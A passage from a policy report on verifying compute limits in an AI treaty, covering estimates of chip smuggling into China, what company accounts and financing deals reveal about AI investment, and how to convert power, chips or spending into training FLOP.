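The agreement is weaker support than it appears because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built a similar model for 2025, while Epoch took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations, so if those reporters overestimated the market, all three estimates are too high. Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates arises because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the newer, faster models.

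ChinaTalk acknowledges that a single case can change such an estimate substantially. Its model gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 afterwards, a 30 per cent increase, although the smuggling being estimated had already taken place.

ChinaTalk has one more independent check. A colleague estimated China's total computing power from the needs of its AI models and got about 2.8 million H100e, the same as the total from counting chips. But smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of that total, so a 50 per cent error in the smuggling estimate would change the total by only 8 per cent.

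Customs data offer a better check because they do not depend on the same reporters. Juniewicz found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records (see the previous section) that is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, that would be around 170,000 H100e through one country. This makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible, but we cannot tell from it whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

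### Finding out too late

Epoch counts a chip as detected if its diversion ever comes to light, even years later, so a detection rate of 25 per cent does not mean that the authorities stop one shipment in four. Epoch expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct the earlier deals. That happened in the Supermicro case, where the public learned about the spring 2025 shipments in March 2026.

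Epoch's list leaves out diversions that are known to have failed, so it doesn't show how many shipments the authorities stopped or what share of attempts succeeded. In the two largest cases, the known attempts to stop the flow came after large quantities had already moved, and in Megaspeed's case imports continued. Late in November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Freedom Bunker. That might stop many illegal deliveries, but it would also stop the legal ones.

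Late discovery still has some value for export controls, because prosecutors can punish the people involved and Nvidia can refuse to service the chips. A limit on training leaves much less time to find smuggled chips. In the ten months between the spring 2025 shipments and the arrests, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could have completed about seventeen runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another.

Some of the delay arises because prosecutors need evidence that will convince a jury, and they may have to keep an investigation secret while they collect it. A treaty could require less evidence for an inspection. For example, the parties could agree in advance that a company that had imported 136,000 GPUs but could show inspectors only 86,000 would have a few weeks to produce the rest. They could then act without first proving where the missing GPUs had gone. Inspectors would also need to test the chips,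 perhaps with the location checks described earlier, since the dummy servers had convincing labels.

### What would change under a treaty

American enforcement has had very little money. CNAS put the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget at about $55 million a year and the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. The White House requested $313 million for the whole bureau in the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million. The requested sum is an eighth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. Governments that considered AI training dangerous enough to limit could easily spend several times as much, so the current record probably understates what a serious effort could find.

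Cooperation from other states might matter more than money. Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* reports that Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Its police therefore have to look for breaches of Singaporean law. They have arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million of servers, and prosecutors brought the case as fraud. If Singapore joined a treaty that required chip movements to be reported, moving the chips without reporting them could itself be an offence. The same would apply to China, whose customs officers have no duty to stop chips that only American law forbids.

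But outsiders could also end up with less Chinese cooperation than they have now. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise them online, universities name them in contracts and companies pledge them to banks as collateral. Journalists and C4ADS relied on that openness. If the Chinese government signed a limit and then wanted to break it, officials could keep such records out of public view and buy chips without a dealer. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud would then be a poor guide to the chance of catching violations, because those crimes are mostly committed against the state that investigates them.

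Chips that are already missing would also be a problem for a treaty. The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate differ by 1.3 million H100e, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. Even a perfect system for tracking new chips would not resolve that uncertainty until China declared its existing stock, and inspectors would still have to look for chips it had left out.

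## Reading AI investment in company accounts and financing deals

Unlike smugglers, the companies that own most of the world's AI chips buy them legally and have to account for the money. Companies listed in the United States publish accounts every quarter and risk prosecution if they falsify them, so their figures are more trustworthy than most of the evidence in the last two sections. However, the figures measure dollars rather than chips, and accounting rules determine what spending each total includes.

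### Which documents show what

| Document | What it shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly and annual reports | Capital expenditure (capex), leases, purchase commitments | Seldom name a site or count chips |
| Cloud provider's contracted revenue | Services that customers have ordered but not yet received | Mixes AI with other services |
| Bond prospectus | Borrower, amount, repayment date, any collateral | May not name a project; many go only to investors |
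| Supplier's accounts | Sales by segment, and any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of revenue | Customer may be unnamed, or only a server assembler |
| Share prospectus | Main contracts, costs and risks | Appears only when a company offers shares |

Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, so it gives earlier notice than capex does. American accounting rules class a lease as a finance lease if it resembles a purchase, usually because it covers most of the asset's useful life, and as an operating lease otherwise. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases. A lease that a company has signed but that has not yet started appears only in a note to the accounts.

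Suppliers' accounts are particularly useful when the customer publishes none. In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that its contracted revenue from business customers had grown by 84 per cent in a year, to $678 billion, or by 25 per cent excluding OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts had grown to about $460 billion, which leaves nearly $220 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had contracts a year earlier, its current share must be even larger. An outsider can therefore work out the minimum an unlisted company has promised to spend with one supplier, but not how much of it will pay for training.

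### Microsoft's spending in one quarter

Microsoft's cash-flow statement combines everything from land to chips in a single line for additions to property and equipment. In *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, that line is $30.9 billion for the first three months of 2026. The company's finance chief, Amy Hood, gives a more detailed breakdown on the quarterly call with investors. The table uses her figures for April to June 2026, except for the leases not yet begun, which come from the company's annual filing as summarised by the technology news site BTW Media.

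| Item | Amount | Could it be AI servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | $41 billion | Partly |
| Short-lived assets, about two thirds of capex | $27 billion | Yes, but also ordinary servers |
| Long-lived assets, the remaining third | $14 billion | No, mostly buildings and sites |
| Finance leases, part of capex | $5.6 billion | Hardly, mainly large data centre sites |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $35.8 billion | Partly, but largely the same spending as capex |
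| Leases not yet begun | $329.1 billion | Hardly, mainly future data centres |

Microsoft could have spent at most about $27 billion on AI servers, and it does not disclose a minimum. Hood described the short-lived assets as mainly CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, reports that this category also included replacements for old servers and network equipment in the quarter to September 2025.

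Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets has since grown quickly. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that capex was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and that about three quarters of it went on short-lived assets. That is about $34 billion, up from roughly $17 billion a year earlier, when the share was half, while total capex rose by only 30 per cent. Microsoft attributed part of the spending to higher memory and storage prices, so the amount of equipment it bought did not double with the spending.

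Short-lived assets rose from two thirds of Microsoft's capex in the June quarter to three quarters. In July the company changed its accounting so that fewer data centre leases count as capex, which could explain the whole rise even if its buying priorities stayed the same. Without finance leases, short-lived assets would already have made up 77 per cent of capex in the June quarter. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report, takes the rise as a sign that Microsoft is favouring equipment that earns money quickly.

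### Plans for 2026

Four companies account for much of the world's spending on data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their spending plans for the calendar year. The table gives the October figures and how much they have changed since January and July.

| Company | Plan in October | Change since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
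| Google | $195–205 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Low end up $20 billion, high end up $10 billion | Low end up $5 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up by less than $30 billion (January figure estimated) | Down $5 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | Up by less than $100 billion | High end down $5 billion |

Microsoft's figure would mislead anyone looking for signs of a slowdown. In April the company expected to spend about $190 billion, so its plan appears to have shrunk by $20 billion in six months. According to BTW Media, $15 billion of that came from the change in accounting. Microsoft had raised the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers the whole of a 15-year life and is normally a finance lease, but it covers only 60 per cent of a 25-year life and can count as an operating lease, even though Microsoft gets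 the same building. The other $5 billion reflects late deliveries of capacity from other companies, as Fitzgerald notes.

This spending now exceeds the cash that some of these companies earn. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. More borrowing gives outsiders more documents to read, but a large company can borrow on its general credit without telling bondholders which data centre the money will build.

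The four companies usually update their plans when they next report, in late January or early February. The largest change in AI finance after October came from one of their customers, Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November and raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which directly or indirectly supply Anthropic with chips or cloud services.

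### Meta's Hyperion data centre

A company can also obtain a data centre without borrowing for it or including the building in its capex. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80 per cent and Meta owns the rest.

Meta put the land and unfinished buildings into the joint venture. A separate company on Blue Owl's side raised most of the money by selling bonds to investors led by the asset manager PIMCO. The joint venture owns the campus and Meta rents all of it, which provides the money to repay the bondholders. The leases initially last only four years, although Meta can extend them, so investors needed protection in case it left early. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves in that time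 and the campus has lost too much value, Meta makes up the difference, up to a cap.

| Part of the deal | Who is responsible | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Blue Owl's financing company | That company's accounts, not Meta's debt |
| Buildings, power and cooling | The joint venture | The venture's accounts; Meta shows its own stake |
| Rent | Meta | A note until the leases begin, then a lease liability |
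| Guarantee | Meta | A note, unless a payment becomes likely |
| Servers | Meta | Capex if Meta buys them |

Meta's debt and capital expenditure figures leave out most of the cost of the buildings. The leases and the guarantee appear in the notes to its accounts, but the lease liability might cover only four years of rent, while the bonds run for more than twenty. The arrangement does much less to hide computing capacity, because the $27 billion does not include servers and a campus of that size is easy to see from above.

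### When the borrower buys the chips

A newer kind of deal keeps the chips themselves out of the large companies' capex. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that banks and the investment firm Blackstone would finance a new company to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and network equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The new company will lease the equipment to Anthropic, and deliveries should begin in 2027.

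Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. It would pay the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt and the sale price of the used equipment. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion.

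The chips will belong to a company that exists only to own them, so an analyst who adds up the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will not count them. They should still appear in Broadcom's revenue and Anthropic's lease commitments. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, a trading platform for shares in private companies, describes an earlier deal with a similar structure, a planned $36 billion loan for Google-designed chips that would reportedly go to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. If that is right, the lenders knew the locations before the public did, but Augment's report relies on unconfirmed accounts of the deal.

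### Counting one data centre several times

Adding figures from different companies causes the opposite problem, double counting. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion. A cloud company agrees to pay $18 billion in rent over 15 years and installs $25 billion of servers, and an AI company promises the cloud company $60 billion for several years of computing. All four figures could appear in truthful accounts and they add up to $113 billion, but the building and servers cost $35 billion. Adding the chip supplier's revenue would count the servers again.

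The same overlap exists in the real figures. Anthropic has promised at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, nearly a third of its total commitments. Those companies pay for the chips and buildings through their own capex and leases, so an analyst can't add their investment to Anthropic's commitments without double counting. Suppliers also buy Anthropic's shares, which creates another overlap because some of that money may return to them as payment for chips or cloud services.

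The safest method is to count each building and each chip once, in its owner's accounts, and to use leases and service contracts only to find out who will use them. The analyst must then find every owner, including companies like the one that will buy Broadcom's chips. The analyst must also keep amounts that cover different periods separate. Microsoft's leases not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in a year, but they start at various times up to 2033 and last up to 20 years. BTW Media cautions that the increase is not the value of the new leases signed that year, since some earlier leases will have begun and left the total.

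### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic is the first independent developer of frontier models to publish a share prospectus. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, OpenAI has submitted one confidentially but put off its listing until 2027, so the public can't yet read it.

Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These obligations run until 2045, and $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The table uses the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for Google, where it uses Rijo's later figure.

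| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Only if there is a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
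| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, depending on a building lease |

These contracts add up to about $644 billion. Even if the official total includes all of them in full, about $250 billion must come from other deals or from amounts above the stated minimums. The official total also leaves out an expected $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google chips and over $20 billion for AMD chips, because those deals have no fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

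Earlier estimates were different. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts that Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, and that MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion in October. The figures measured different things, so the increase does not show that Anthropic ordered over $350 billion of computing in five weeks.

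The prospectus also shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for up to $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Outsiders can't tell how much of that was training, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing among these uses. It also doesn't disclose how much power its capacity draws.

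### Whether accounts could show a pause

Most of Anthropic's payments would continue through a pause in training. Reuters found that about 80 per cent of the spending in the September draft was impossible to cancel or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. Steady payments would therefore not be evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise to stop training. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, would be a much clearer sign that the company needed less computing, but it could cancel for reasons unrelated to training.

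A long pause might lead Anthropic to move chips from training to serving customers, in which case the cost of serving them should rise and research spending should fall. But a large increase in its own staff's use of Claude could keep the research figure high. Quarterly figures would also barely show a six-week delay, the length of the postponement that Amodei announced. Anthropic also decides how to divide the cost of shared machines, and an auditor checks its method against accounting rules, not against a limit on training.

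### How much warning financial data gives

Anthropic usually orders computing 12 to 18 months before needing it, so its commitments can give more than a year's notice. Microsoft's leases show plans up to seven years ahead. Outsiders still have to wait for companies to publish this information. Listed companies normally do so a few weeks after a quarter ends, and others often take much longer. For example, Anthropic made one of its financing agreements with Broadcom in March 2026, but its prospectus did not appear until late October.

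A supplier's filing sometimes reveals an AI developer's spending before the developer's own filing appears. According to the investment firm InterCapital, SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Anthropic published its own prospectus five months later.

Anyone relying on early orders would have missed much of Anthropic's recent growth. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded its capacity and it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, compared with less than $9 billion spent on all its computing in the previous six months. The public didn't learn of the purchase until November. Existing data centres presumably supplied this capacity, so satellite images would have shown the buildings but not the change of customer. A company that wanted to exceed a limit on training could rent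 in the same way, at a higher price and with almost no public warning.

Accounts can also fail to reveal large chip purchases. The servers in the $120 million order that the broker William arranged cost $50,000 per H100. At that price, the 10,000-chip cluster in the seventeen-day example would cost about $500 million, roughly 1 per cent of Microsoft's capex in one quarter. Hood's "three quarters" is too imprecise to reveal such a purchase, and even in exact figures it would not look unusual.

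### Unlisted companies and state money

Public accounts work best for tracking large American companies, and much of the other investment is harder to follow. A stock market listing can make a company's spending much easier to track. Before SpaceX's shares began trading in June, outsiders knew about its AI business mainly from press reports, permits and photographs, such as those of the turbines in Memphis. The company has since disclosed plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and another $278 billion in 2027 to expand its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua.

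In China, Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts because they are listed, while ByteDance is private. Huawei has no listed shares but issues annual reports, though it does not disclose in them how many AI chips it makes. State support makes the figures harder to interpret. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, and the companies it invests in may also receive cheap land, electricity or loans from local governments. If a data centre gets its site and power at a discount, its reported spending will be lower than the same centre would cost elsewhere, and an analyst who estimates capacity from that spending will get too low a figure.

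In the Gulf, state-backed companies without listed shares, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX and Saudi Arabia's Humain, also invest in AI. Some of their spending appears in the accounts of American partners and suppliers. A project that a government pays for directly and builds with a friendly state's suppliers need not appear in any public accounts. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would probably finance it this way.

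### What governments could see

Governments can see payments that companies never publish. Most have a financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks. The US unit, the Treasury's FinCEN, already works with the Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2023 the two agencies asked banks to label reports of suspected export-control evasion with a standard keyword. Wasil and colleagues' proposal to flag large purchases of AI hardware would extend this system to buyers who have broken no law.

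Such an agency could learn more than public accounts show. It might see a deposit before the chips left the factory, and it could trace a shell company's money to the real owner. A $500 million payment is too small to notice in Microsoft's accounts, but it would stand out if it came from a small trading company. American agencies also have an advantage abroad because many dollar payments between foreign banks pass through banks in the United States.

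Buyers could avoid much of this scrutiny. A Chinese company that buys Huawei chips in yuan through a Chinese bank leaves no record in the American banking system. A buyer could split an order among many companies or describe the chips as ordinary office equipment. Google can also move its own TPUs between departments without a bank transfer. Even when a payment attracts attention, the bank knows only who paid whom and what was on the invoice, so investigators still have to find the machines and establish what they are doing.

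## From power, chips or money to training compute

Accounts give an analyst dollars, sales records give chips and satellite images give megawatts, but a compute threshold is a number of FLOP. Three formulas connect them:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server and IT overhead)

peak speed = chips × FLOP/s per chip

training compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × share of chips used for the run

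The overhead accounts for computing equipment other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The last term is 1 if every chip is used to train the same model and 0 if they are all used to answer customers' questions. An analyst who knows the number of chips, for instance from sales data, can skip the first formula.

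### One building at Abilene

Each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene can draw about 147 megawatts, by Epoch's estimate. With a peak PUE of 1.4, about 105 of those megawatts are IT power. Suppose one building is full of Nvidia B200 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 under the name GB200 NVL72. Each chip draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power of the whole server at 1,833 watts per chip, and the remaining IT equipment adds about 14 per cent, for a total of roughly 2,090 watts per chip, or 1.74 times the power of the chip alone.

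If a run uses every chip for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 per cent utilisation, the calculation is:

105,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips

50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.8 million s × 1 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The peak speed equals that of about 127,000 H100s. The resulting training compute, from one of eight buildings, is around 70 times that of the 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier examples. It is also more than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that an undated Epoch AI summary gives for Grok 4, the largest training run known when Epoch wrote the summary.

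### Checking the chip figures

The speed of a chip is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is twice the speed used above. NVIDIA's figures normally assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so Epoch halves the figure. SemiAnalysis lists the speed without sparsity as 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and confirms the 1,200 watts.

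The number of chips is harder to check because the industry counts them in several ways. Crusoe (2025), the builder, announced that each building could hold up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks holding 3.6 million chips, which would need about 7.5 gigawatts in a single building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* interprets the figure as 50,000 individual chips. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* assumes 50,000 boards per building with two chips each, or 800,000 chips across the campus.

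Only Epoch's interpretation fits the campus's total power capacity, which Crusoe gives as 1.2 gigawatts. Divided among 800,000 chips, that would leave 1,500 watts for each, including its share of the cooling, but the server alone needs 1,833 watts per chip.

The calculated number of chips matches Crusoe's figure of 50,000, but Epoch AI's power estimates partly depend on Crusoe's own figures. The match therefore mainly shows that those figures are consistent and that the overhead is about right. Oracle, which owns the chips, provided further support in September 2026, when an executive told investors that six buildings represented 618 megawatts. Epoch AI points out that this is 103 megawatts per building, though Oracle may have been repeating the design figure.

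If the developer discloses nothing, the analyst has to infer the type of chip. Epoch assumes that owners install chips about three months after buying them, so it infers that a Microsoft data centre that opened in spring 2025 contains B200s and that a Google one from early 2026 contains two generations of TPU. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch cut its estimate for Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An industry expert had told its analysts that 129,000 H100s were not in the buildings they had assumed, and that another building was not for AI.

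### Starting from money

Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility connections for the other $12 billion. An analyst can therefore use either of two conversions:

IT power in gigawatts = total capital cost ÷ $38 billion

IT power in gigawatts = spending on servers and networks ÷ $26 billion

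For one Abilene building, a capital cost of $3.9 billion implies 103 megawatts, which the three formulas above convert to training compute. Epoch calculated the $3.9 billion from the building's power, so this isn't an independent test. The analyst must also know whether a company's gigawatt figure refers to total facility power, which typically costs only $30 billion per gigawatt because part of it goes to cooling.

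Developers that rent their chips need a different conversion:

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch used this method to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. It put Anthropic's spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and its price at $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e (90 per cent interval 145,000 to 298,000). Epoch estimated the spending rate from press reports of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

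OpenAI provides a partial test of this method because it has disclosed that its computing used 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch estimates a capacity of 1.74 million H100e from the 1.9 gigawatts, and 1.64 million, or 6 per cent less, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. But for the end of 2024, the estimate from spending is 506,000 H100e, almost a third higher than the 384,000 estimated from power.

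The power and spending figures agree less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain some of the difference. OpenAI also had a reason to skew its estimate, since it was addressing investors, though it is not clear whether a high or a low figure would have helped it more.

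### Why capex gives only a loose ceiling

Microsoft's capex was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026. If all of it had gone on AI servers and networks, it would have paid for about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, or 1.9 million H100e of B200s. But only about $27 billion went on short-lived assets, which include servers, so the upper bound is roughly 1.3 million H100e. The actual figure was lower because not all of those assets were AI servers.

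Most of the world's AI chips are used for work other than training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI that add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, so the five developers used around 31 per cent, much of it to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes that most AI computing probably goes to other uses.

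The ceiling can also be too low. You et al. cite an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for over $20,000. Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast, so Amazon pays less than a third as much for the same peak speed. A company with cheap chips of its own could therefore install more capacity for a given budget than the standard $26 billion per gigawatt implies. A developer that rents everything could also train a very large model with almost no capital spending. A firm ceiling must include rented capacity and assume the cheapest and most efficient chips on the market.

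### Why the same megawatts yield more each year

Newer chips do more calculations per unit of energy. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for IT power per chip, including overhead. The last row comes from its projection for a second Stargate site, in *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Speed in H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690 |
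| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Chips projected for Shackelford | – | – | 2,590 |

A 105-megawatt building full of H100s would reach 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, instead of 7 × 10²⁶. With the chips that Epoch expects at Shackelford, it would reach 1.5 × 10²⁷. Epoch has found that the cost of chips per watt barely changes over time, so a dollar, like a watt, buys more computing each year. It estimates almost exactly the same capital cost per gigawatt at Shackelford as at Abilene, although Shackelford would provide more than twice the computing per gigawatt.

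OpenAI's growth shows the same effect. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, its power capacity grew about 9.5 times, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch estimates that its computing capacity grew 17 times. But only the power figures come from OpenAI. Epoch assumed that the company's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, so the gain in computing capacity per watt is also an estimate.

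A limit on megawatts would therefore become looser every year unless the parties kept lowering it. An owner could also replace the servers in an existing building and get far more computing from the same power supply. Someone who estimated the building's computing capacity from its opening date would miss the upgrade unless the new chips appeared in sales records or accounts.

### Utilisation, run length and number format

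Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from one another, and because large runs stop when equipment fails. Outsiders can rarely measure what share of peak speed a run achieves, so they assume a value. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose lower values than Epoch normally uses because they assumed these companies trained on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but move data more slowly. At 15 per cent, the Abilene building would reach only 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

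The length of a run is often just as uncertain. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges imply between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days, a more than fourfold difference. Epoch could not narrow the range further, even with satellite images of the Arizona data centre that it believed OpenAI had used.

Small errors in opening dates matter at this scale. In April 2026, after a post by Oracle, Epoch moved its estimated opening of Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene from 1 April to late May. If both buildings had been training for those seven weeks, they could have completed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the entire 90-day run in the example.

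Developers can also choose how many bits to use for each number. A B200 does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so a 16-bit run would reach about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days. Epoch believes most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit unless the developer states otherwise, an exception that applied to only one model in their sample. If a compute threshold counts every FLOP equally, a developer using 16-bit numbers can train for twice as long on the same chips as one using 8-bit numbers. The US rule on remote access largely avoids this problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits.

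### How much computing goes into the final run

The share of chips used for the run is the hardest number to estimate. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Much of the research spending went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing, or about 7 per cent of its total spending on computing.

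The split comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch also had to interpret a $1 billion figure for research computing that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". It assumed two years and so counted $2 billion.

Newer figures show that the split between research and inference changes quickly, and in different directions at different companies. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. If final training runs again took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference took about 40 per cent. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. The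 share may be low partly because the company was short of capacity for customers.

The share prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai reveal more about final training runs than Anthropic's does, because both companies disclosed their research computing and publish most of their models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
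| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether this is true.

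These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The percentages can help us guess what a company normally does, but they place no limit on what it could do. Five per cent of a year's computing equals every chip working on one model for 18 days. With the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and 35 per cent utilisation, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company's average is also a poor guide to a particular building, which might spend a whole quarter on one run or do no training at all.

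More capacity does not necessarily mean larger runs either. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. An analyst who scaled up GPT-4.5's training compute in line with OpenAI's spending would have wrongly predicted an increase.

### How the errors combine

The table shows the Abilene example with one input changed at a time. The IT power range allows for a factor-of-1.4 error in either direction, as in the earlier section on satellite images.

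| Input | Value in the example | Alternative | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 105 MW | 75 to 147 MW | 4.9 × 10²⁶ to 9.6 × 10²⁶ |
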